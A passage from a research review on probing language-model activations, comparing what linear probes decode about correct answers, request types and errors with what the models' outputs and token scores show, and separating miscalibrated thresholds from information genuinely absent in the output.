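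As of December 2026, no published study appears to have decoded the content of a user's next message from a text chat model's activations. Probes that predict a model's own future output do not do this. A probe trained on the user turns that Qwen3.5-27B writes after a maths answer, for example, would learn to predict a copy of the question. Researchers would need to train the probe on messages from real users and check that it predicts them better than simple cues in the conversation do.

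Such a probe is unlikely to decode the exact wording of the user's next message, which begins only after the whole answer, often hundreds of tokens later. It could more plausibly predict a broad property, such as whether the user will object or ask for more, since the planning results suggest that early hidden states sometimes indicate the general course of the model's own output. But the model determines its own output, whereas a user's reply also depends on what that person wants and knows, and the conversation may reveal little of either.

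## How much do models encode that they fail to state?

For questions with known answers, researchers have measured how often a model's activations indicate the right answer when its output does not. Several of the reported gaps are large, but they are measured on different scales, and the size of each depends on which output the researchers compared with the activations.

### Choosing among thirty answers

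The claim that models know more than they show goes back to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). They had four small models answer questions in free text and trained linear probes to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the chat version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. For the base version, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the best token-probability score.

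Detecting a wrong answer is not the same as knowing the right one, because a probe might only pick up the model's uncertainty. The researchers therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. They compared its choice with the greedy answer, the most common answer and a random one. These are the results for the base model, in per cent correct:

| Task | Greedy answer | Most common of 30 | Random one of 30 | Probe's choice |
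|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63 | 65 | 54 | 62 |
| Arithmetic problems (Math) | 25 | 49 | 36 | 60 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias) | 69 | 62 | 58 | 83 |

On arithmetic, the probe's advantage is 35 points over the greedy answer but only 11 points over a simple vote. On trivia there is no advantage at all. The Winobias result is the strongest, since the probe beats every other method by at least 14 points. (The task is to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences where gender stereotypes can mislead.)

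In the best-known example, the chat version was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe chose Blaenavon, the right answer. The probe recovered the right answer less often in the base model. On trivia questions where that model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice from the 30 answers. Orgad and colleagues report larger gains for the chat version, of 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. They grouped the questions by how the sampled answers turned out, however, so in some groups the most common answer is wrong by definition.

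### A score for pairs of answers

A single chosen answer says little about how a model ranks the alternatives. The pairwise measure of knowledge from Gekhman and colleagues captures that ranking. For one question it is:

K(q) = (1/N) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here q is the question, and the sum runs over all N pairs of a correct answer a and a wrong answer b. S is a score computed from the model, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question.

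Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so there are two correct answers, and we add three wrong ones. That makes six pairs. Imagine that the two kinds of score rank the candidates like this, from highest to lowest:

- Probe: George Eliot, Jane Austen, Mary Ann Evans, Charlotte Brontë, Thomas Hardy
- Token probability: Jane Austen, George Eliot, Mary Ann Evans, Charlotte Brontë, Thomas Hardy

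The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, missing only the pair of Evans and Austen, so internal knowledge is 5/6, or 0.83. Token probability puts Austen above both correct answers and gets four pairs right, so external knowledge is 4/6, or 0.67. The difference is 17 percentage points, or 25% of external knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues report the relative figure. They also record whether a score ranks every pair correctly, which they call full knowledge and which neither score achieves in this example.

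The study used about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each has a single answer that is hard to guess. The models were the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it. Another language model judged which candidates were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%.

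They tested three external scores:

- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage
- P(True), for which they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the word "True"

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on 500 questions of each kind, pairing the correct answer with a sampled wrong one. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than questions the model can answer from ones it can't. No person, product or book in the test questions appeared in the probe's training set, so the probe could not have learned the test answers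 there.

The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, or 40% overall. P(True) was the best external score every time, so these figures compare the probe with the models' judgements of answers supplied to them, rather than with what the models would write when asked the question. Llama's gap is small largely because it judges supplied answers well. The gap would be considerably larger if the probe were compared with Llama's probability of producing the answer.

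In a smaller experiment with 200 samples per question, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%, close to the much smaller Llama's. We can't tell from four models whether the gap shrinks with size, and even the largest of them is small by the standards of late 2026.

Under the formal definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every possible external score. The researchers could test only three external scores, so a better one might narrow the gap. They describe their result as a lower bound because a better probe might widen it.

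### How much the probe helps in choosing an answer

Gekhman and colleagues also used each score to choose one answer from the samples. The table lists the percentage of correct choices beneath each model's relative gap in K.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gap in K | 14 | 48 | 57 |
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
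| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

The gains are much smaller than the gaps in K suggest. Gemma has the largest gap of the three models, yet its probe gets only one more question in a hundred right than greedy decoding does. This is because K is calculated over every pair of a right and a wrong answer. If a correct answer ranks above 99 wrong ones and below a single wrong one, K is 0.99, but the top choice is still wrong. A large gap in K therefore means that the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's verdicts do, not that the model has identified the right answer but writes a different one.

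Another obstacle is that, for many questions, the model never produced the right answer, though the probe would have picked it. Adding the reference answer to the answers the model wrote raises the probe's average accuracy from 23.7% to 32%.

### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where sampling failed, the probe still scored the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

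Luck probably explains little of this. The paper's figures for its judge suggest that a question about someone's spouse had about a hundred or more different candidate answers, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. A more serious worry is that the added answer could stand out by its form, because it is the only candidate the model did not write and it comes from the same database as the correct answers in the probe's training set.

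The paper illustrates hidden knowledge with a question about which company produces the Volvo B58. The name of the vehicle seems to give the answer away, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is Volvo Buses. Gemma-2-9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
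| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four. Its knowledge of the fact scores 0.375 when measured by the probability of the answer, 0.625 by P(True), 1 by the probe, and 0.25, the lowest, by the length-adjusted probability. P(True) fails on one of its pairs because it scores Volvo Buses and BMW Group equally.

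"Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples, but "Volvo" did, and the judge accepted it as correct. The example is therefore not one of the 9% of cases in which the model never wrote a right answer. Although the probe ranks the answers perfectly, it gives Volvo Buses a probability of only 0.465, which would count as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5. The second correct answer scores 0.080, only slightly above BMW Group at 0.065.

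No one knows why a model would rank an answer first internally but almost never write it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate the probability on one answer and leave almost none for others that were once plausible, but they did not test this.

### Answers among the runner-up tokens

Some unstated answers can be found without a probe. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the tokens to which a model assigns the highest probability when it begins its answer. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model might write "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which a correct answer appears among the k most probable tokens. Both sides of the comparison are behavioural evidence, because it sets the model's most probable token against the next few.

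They report that Llama3-8B scores 17.2% with one token and 57.9% with five on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The second figure does not match their appendix, which gives this model 48.3% for the most popular subjects, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for the most obscure, though the rise is large either way. Llama3-70B scores 57.8% for the most popular subjects, so they may have mixed up the two models.

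It is less clear how much of this reflects knowledge, because a token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Wellington" would match "Washington". Llama3-8B reaches 90.5% on the popular subjects with 100 tokens to choose from, and with that many chances some matches are bound to be accidental.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how many answers the models could have stated. The prompt had told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and they often did. Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list, then had the model continue from the most probable remaining token. On the popular DBpedia subjects, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama3-70B gained the most, rising from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B barely changed. Permission to say "unsure" therefore suppresses some correct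 answers, but far fewer than the Hits@5 figures suggest.

### What kind of help a request needs

The gap is not limited to facts. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's activations show what a request would require of an AI agent that can use tools. They classify requests by three yes-or-no properties:

- Source: does the request need information from outside the model and the prompt?
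- Transformation: does it need calculation, comparison or other processing?
- World effect: does it ask for something to change, such as a booking or a payment?

Together, the three properties give eight classes. These range from requests with none of the properties, such as asking which element has the symbol Fe, to requests with all three, such as asking to have this month's utility bills looked up and the largest paid.

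The researchers trained one linear probe per property on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then compared the probes with the same model's written classifications. The prompt for these defined the properties and gave four worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so guessing would score 12.5%. All results are percentages. The first two columns cover the 920 requests in the main test, and the last covers 220 requests with misleading wording.

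| Model | Probes | Classification in words | Probes, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 | 58.2 |

The probes are more accurate than the written classifications by 25 to 38 percentage points. For Llama, the probes got all three labels right and the written classification did not on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse happened on 3.6%. Most of Llama's written errors were about the source of the information, which the written labels got right 78.8% of the time and the probe 97.3%. The two were almost equal on whether a request would change anything, with the written labels right 98.0% of the time and the probe 99.2%.

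This is good evidence that the hidden states contain the distinctions, but weaker evidence that the models fail to state something they have already worked out, because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the prompt had only four. Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, without using the language models. A classifier that used only single words and word pairs got 83.3% of the main test right, and the best got 86.0%, both higher than all four models' written answers. Much of the probes' lead may come from learning where the researchers draw the line between classes, which is partly a matter of convention. For example, they classify a request to find a hotel as changing nothing, even if the user probably means to book one.

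The requests with misleading wording make a better test of what the activations add. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check current inventory, but the answer is in the request. On requests like this, the best text classifier's accuracy fell to 38.6%, while the probes' accuracy stayed between 58.2% and 62.3%. The hidden states therefore carry information about a request's meaning that these classifiers miss, although the probes were still wrong about four times in ten. The paper has no written classifications for this set, so the gap between the probes and written classifications is unknown where it would be most informative.

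### Cause and effect against common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie*, whose strict definition of "encode" appeared earlier, reports the largest difference between a probe and a plain answer. Its main test uses 80 questions from the causal reasoning benchmark CLadder, all with prompts that contradict common sense. In one, smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer based on the prompt's evidence was Yes. Qwen2.5-7B answered No, but a probe on the same hidden state returned Yes.

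Across eight models, the probe's accuracy was at least 96.9%. The models' own answers, taken from the probabilities of Yes and No, were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between probe and answers persisted from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Ding and Zhang had fitted the probe only to questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, so it could not have learned to give the opposite of the commonsense answer.

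The gap depends heavily on the format of the question. In a separate comparison of formats, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked to answer Yes or No to whether one thing caused another. It was right 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between option A, that the first causes the second, and option B, the reverse. The model can therefore state the causal direction, but it usually fails to do so when it has to answer Yes or No. A researcher who had compared the probe with the A/B answers would have found no gap.

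The size of the main result should also be treated with some caution, because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct label is partly tied to the question's format. On a controlled set they built to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's Yes and No answers were both always right. This supports the claim that causal direction is decodable, but it shows no gap between the probe and the answers. In another check, the gap persisted across five different wordings, though it was as small as 26 points for one of them.

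Ding and Zhang also tried to correct the wrong answers by changing the activations. Adjusting the hidden state along the single direction they had identified had almost no effect on the answers. Replacing the whole hidden state at layer 27 with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 24 of the 42 questions Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong. The replacement state came from a different question, so the correction does not show that the original state held an answer the model could have used.

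## How much of the gap disappears when the output is read more carefully?

A written YES or NO shows which answer scored higher but not by how much. The size of that difference can hold much of the information that a probe finds. Researchers who compare a probe with the written answers alone may therefore credit the hidden states with information that was also in the output scores.

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy made an early case for reading a model's probabilities directly in their 2023 paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model has learned subject–verb agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next, but asking adds a demand that can hide what the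 model has learned. Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct probabilities usually gave results at least as good as prompting did, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain word prediction. Direct measurement requires access to the probabilities, however, and OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted the paper.

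Villuri and colleagues ask the same thing of probes: how much does a probe find that the model's own scores do not show?

### A model that always answers YES

Their main test uses the 1,200 logic questions to which Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES. Half of the conclusions are invalid, and each of these contains one change in meaning, such as a negation or two people exchanging roles. The questions follow 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on structures left out of its training data.

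The model answers YES whenever its logit margin, m = u·h, is above zero. Its answers are right 50% of the time, although the margin has an AUC of 0.887 and the probe has an AUC of 0.964.

Four invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions perfectly and still answer no better than chance:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a threshold of 0 | Answer with a threshold of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
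| Valid | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.8 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1. But all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES to all four and gets only two right. Moving the threshold to 4.1 makes every answer right without changing anything inside the model.

In the real data, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins follow a bell curve, about one in half a million would fall below zero, so it is unsurprising that none of the 1,200 trials produced a NO. The best threshold was 2.93 logits. At that margin, YES gets about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO, and the evidence about validity shifts this share by only a few percentage points.

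### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations by comparing the margin with the probe:

- Miscalibration: the margins rank valid conclusions above invalid ones, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Anyone who can see the logits can recover the verdict.
- Concealment: a probe ranks the conclusions better than the margins do. Some of the information in the hidden states does not reach the balance between YES and NO.
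- Absence: neither the margins nor the probe does much better than chance. The paper's own word is "undetected", which is more careful, because a better probe might still find something.

If the 4.4 and the 3.8 in the table were swapped, one of the four valid–invalid pairs would be in the wrong order, and no threshold could get more than three answers right. A probe that still separated the two valid conclusions from the two invalid ones would show concealment.

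Miscalibration and concealment can occur together, as in Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the gap between its answers and the probe is miscalibration. The concealed part is the 0.076 AUC difference between the probe and the margin (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096).

A misplaced threshold does not explain every gap, however. Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% relative gap in factual knowledge by ranking answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all the scores would not change those rankings. Under this classification, the gap is concealment, at least relative to the output scores they tried.

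### Moving the threshold

To correct the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, and the threshold hardly varied between rounds.

Accuracy could not have risen much further, because the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. Their averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 80.5% of conclusions correctly, which is almost exactly what the researchers got.

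The researchers could also set the threshold without labelled answers, by placing it at the median margin. This gave the same 81.0%, but it relies on the fact that half the conclusions are valid, which is information available to the tester but not to the model. The repair therefore shows that the margins contain a good deal of information about validity, but not that the model could have determined where to set the threshold when it answered a single question. A single threshold also does not suit every prompt. When the researchers applied a threshold from one wording to another, accuracy was between 77% and 83% if the two wordings had similar offsets, and between 63% and 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

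Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted threshold, also bringing accuracy to about 81%. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins before and after adding them:

| Qwen3-0.6B | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations from zero | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
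| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples shifted the margins so that they were centred on zero, but barely changed the AUC. On these figures, accuracy rose mostly because the model learned how often to answer NO, not because it learned the task. The order of the individual trials also changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79), so this does not quite explain the whole effect.

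To test whether the same explanation holds for other models and prompts, the researchers combined five models with three wordings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options. Across the 90 of these 120 configurations whose labels were words with a suitable meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margins ranked the conclusions.

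The wording of a prompt seems to have changed the threshold more than the model's underlying judgement. For any one model, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less across prompts than accuracy did. Correcting the threshold also removed most of the differences in accuracy between prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.022.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, for instance "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. Here the explanation breaks down. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The model could tell them apart but attached the letters the wrong way round, and moving the threshold cannot fix that. (Letters made answers much better in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, but there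 each letter stood for an option written out in the prompt.)

Preference training did not create the offset. The 0.6B base model already answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4B base model had almost no offset and got 91.4% right.

### Larger models have less to conceal on this task

The table shows the results of the same logic trials for three sizes of Qwen3. "Free-form" means the model wrote its reply with no set format, and "forced choice" means the researchers compared the model's scores for YES and NO.

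| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced choice with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The two larger models have well-placed thresholds, so fitting new ones makes almost no difference. The 8B model seems worse than the 4B model on written answers alone, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and the researchers counted these as wrong. It got 93.7% of the others right. Replies without a verdict are a third cause of the gap, after the threshold and concealment, and have nothing to do with logic.

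The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. The interval at 8B runs from 0.000 to 0.019, so the remaining advantage may be very small. But part of the narrowing comes from the task becoming easy. With an AUC of 0.980 at 8B, the margin puts only 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order, and no probe could improve on that by more than 0.020. The probe removes about two thirds of the margin's misordered pairs at 0.6B and still removes a little under half at 8B. A harder test might show more concealment in the larger models.

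The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong, and the probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. But across all trials the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore give a net gain of about 22 correct answers.

### Mazes

Villuri and colleagues also tried a task that Qwen3-0.6B can barely do, to check that their test didn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. They asked the model to check statements about mazes, and wrote the false statements so that their wording didn't reveal that they were false. The model again answered YES to everything.

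On mazes that took four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The researchers classify this result as undetected. On mazes that took two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The easy mazes deserve more attention than the paper gives them. The probe's advantage there is 0.118, larger than on the logic trials, and the margin's AUC is only 0.587, so a new threshold could repair little. For this model and task, most of what the probe can find is concealed rather than miscalibrated, which fits poorly with the paper's general message that the verdict is usually available in the logits. Concealment may be greatest when a model has only partly solved a problem. That would also explain why it nearly vanishes on logic problems that the larger models solve easily, but results from one small model at two levels of maze difficulty cannot settle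 the question.

Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and in English and that no model exceeded 8 billion parameters. They did not change any activations, so the probes show what can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. Their trend with size is based on three models from one family. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and we cannot tell from these results whether a probe would find anything in them that their token probabilities miss.

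### Which output should a probe have to beat?

A question with two fixed answer words has one obvious margin, but the output on a multiple-choice question can be read in several ways. Which one is used can determine whether the probe does better than the output.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested a very simple kind of probe. They took 50 labelled questions, averaged the hidden states for correct and for incorrect answers, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for scoring new answers. They tried it on 12 models with between 1.2 and 14.8 billion parameters and compared it with two readings of the output:

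- In cloze scoring, the model sees the question without the options, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answers' full texts.
- In a lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the researcher compares the scores of the letters.

Three of the benchmarks test general and scientific knowledge, which gives 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of them but lost to the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, it was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind.

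An earlier version of this paper, titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, covered five models and used the probability of each answer's text, adjusted for length, as its output baseline. The gains over that baseline were large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 46% to 59% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The newer results don't contradict these, because the direction still beats cloze scoring nearly every time. Anyone who cites the earlier gains as evidence of hidden knowledge should say which output baseline they were measured against.

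A lettered prompt lets the model compare the options before it answers, which cloze scoring does not, so using one is more than a closer reading of the same output. The result shows that these models can express the knowledge under a suitable prompt, but not that it was already visible in the cloze scores.

TruthfulQA is the exception in the newer results as well. The direction beat the output in every model but Qwen2.5-14B, 11 of the 12, by up to 41.3 points. A direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. They suggest that the hidden states represent whether the text of an answer is true, and that outputs reflect this more closely in larger models. If they are right, the gap in smaller models is concealment, but it may not last as models improve.

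Token scores can also mislead in the other direction, when the model is about to do something other than answer the tester's question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), prompts asked for a forecast but also quoted a multiple-choice item with its own instruction. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter that answered the quoted item. A tester who looked only at the intended options would still get a score for each at that position, but the scores would be little guide to the model's forecast. When the researchers deleted the instruction inside the quoted item, three Qwen3 models wrote forecasts in all 32 cases that judges checked per model. It is therefore worth checking that the answer words have most of the probability before trusting a margin.

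### Probes that mostly detect uncertainty

Many probes predict whether the model is about to make a mistake, not whether a statement is true. When a model is uncertain, it tends to spread its probability over many tokens and make more mistakes. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting uncertainty, which anyone with access to the token probabilities can already see.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how large this overlap is. He trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token of ordinary text, that is, how low a probability it would give to the word that actually came next. He then calculated partial correlations, which show how closely the probe's score follows the model's error once the part that both share with some other variable has gone. These are the results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

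| Variables taken into account | Correlation between probe and error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the length of the hidden state vector | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the entropy (spread) of the output probabilities | 0.211 |

Across 14 models, controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the vector lowered the correlation by 60.3% on average. The reduction ranged from 43.8% to 75.8%, with GPT-2 at the favourable end.

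Some correlation remains in most models, and Carmichael tested it further by training a small network to predict the errors from the final hidden state and controlling for its predictions too. This reduced the remaining correlation at GPT-2's best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. Because the small network uses a hidden state, this report counts it as representational evidence, although Carmichael describes it as a reading of the output. The control is stricter than any comparison with token probabilities alone, and the middle of GPT-2 still held some information that the small network did not recover.

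How much of the gap remains depends greatly on the model. With confidence controlled for, the correlation was 0.313 in Mistral-7B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only about 0.09 in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Probes with more capacity did not restore it in Llama-3.2-3B. In one of the Pythia models, the information was present early in training but had largely disappeared by the end, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text. A probe's success in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another, even one of the same size.

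The practical benefit is also smaller than it first appears. Suppose one monitor flags the 20% of tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be wrong, and another flags the 20% with the lowest output confidence. In GPT-2, the errors that the probe catches and the confidence monitor misses make up 14.9% of all errors. But flagging tokens at random in place of the probe would give 13.0%, because two monitors that flag different tokens will catch some different errors. When each monitor flags 10% of tokens, the figures are 10.8% for the probe and 8.1% for random flagging. Carmichael applied the probes to question answering and reports similar catch rates, mostly between 10.9% and 13.4%, but gives no random comparison for those tasks.

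His 60% figure is for errors in predicting the next word of a text, so we can't assume it holds for every kind of probe. A probe for whether an argument is valid or who wrote a book may overlap with confidence much more or much less.

### What hidden states add to everything else

Confidence is only one part of the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from as many parts as they could and then asked how much better it became with hidden states. Their baseline combined the answer itself, its format, its full text, the token scores and agreement among repeated samples, and the prompt. They trained a simple classifier on each kind of information and another to combine the resulting scores. The hidden states then came in as one more score:

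gain = AUC(baseline + hidden states) − AUC(baseline)

They tested this on two tasks from computer security. In the first, a model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an error meant giving a number that does not exist. The second used multiple-choice questions, and its baseline in the table includes both the option the model chose and its full reply.

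| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states predict errors best on the catalogue numbers, with AUCs above 0.9, but they add least there because most of the errors can be detected from the invented number itself. For Qwen, a classifier given only the number had an AUC of 0.983.

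A high baseline limits how big the gain can be, as it did for the larger models on the logic trials. If we divide each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, the four results are surprisingly similar, between 14% and 17%. On this view, the hidden states add about the same modest amount in each case, and the tasks differ mainly in how much can be learned from the output alone.

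The Llama result also shows how an incomplete baseline inflates the gain from hidden states. Llama usually explains its choice. When the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, the hidden states added 0.060. Adding the explanation to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.039, and the combined system's performance hardly changed. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore available in the explanation.

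*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict where models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, and a careful reading of the output puts its probe's advantage in doubt. The probe had an AUC of about 0.76, well ahead of a classifier that read the model's written reasoning (0.599) and a check that queried the model twice (0.668). But a predictor fitted to the entropy of the output reached 0.727. With only 135 families of problems, the interval for the difference between the probe and this predictor runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the study doesn't establish which is better.

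The study also reports that adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised its score from 0.705 to 0.772. But that baseline did worse than entropy alone, so some of the gain may only make up for combining the signals poorly. Li and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their baseline did not fall far below any of its parts.

### A case where uncertainty shows almost nothing

Ordinary output signals sometimes miss what a probe finds easily. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding one or multiplying by ten. The models then continued from the wrong number. In all five model variants (3 to 8 billion parameters), a probe distinguished these conversations from correct ones with an AUC above 0.98.

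The researchers compared the probe with six measures of uncertainty in the output, such as the highest entropy at any token and the average gap between the two most probable tokens. None of the measures they report had an AUC above 0.70, and the probe's AUC was 0.41 higher on average. Asking the models to state their confidence did not help either. They mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their final answers were wrong about equally often whichever value they gave.

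One of the low figures is more informative than it seems. In the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering, peak entropy had an AUC of 0.308 because conversations with an error tended to have lower peak entropy than correct ones. Treating low entropy as the sign of an error would give an AUC of 0.692.

This comparison differs from the one Villuri and colleagues made, so the result is weaker evidence of large-scale concealment than it looks. Their margin is the model's own score on the question the probe answers. The six measures used by Goel and colleagues show how sure the model is of its next words, and a model can be entirely sure of the next multiplication while working from a wrong number. A fairer test of the output would be to ask the model whether the earlier step was correct and read the margin between its two answers. The probe's detection was nearly perfect, but it had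 little bearing on what the models went on to do, since it predicted which final answers would be wrong hardly better than chance.

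## Does a successful probe show that the model knows or uses what is decoded?

Decodable information may make little visible difference to what a model writes, as the planted arithmetic errors showed. A probe may also succeed without finding the information in the model, either by learning the task from its own training labels or by relying on wording that gives the label away.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

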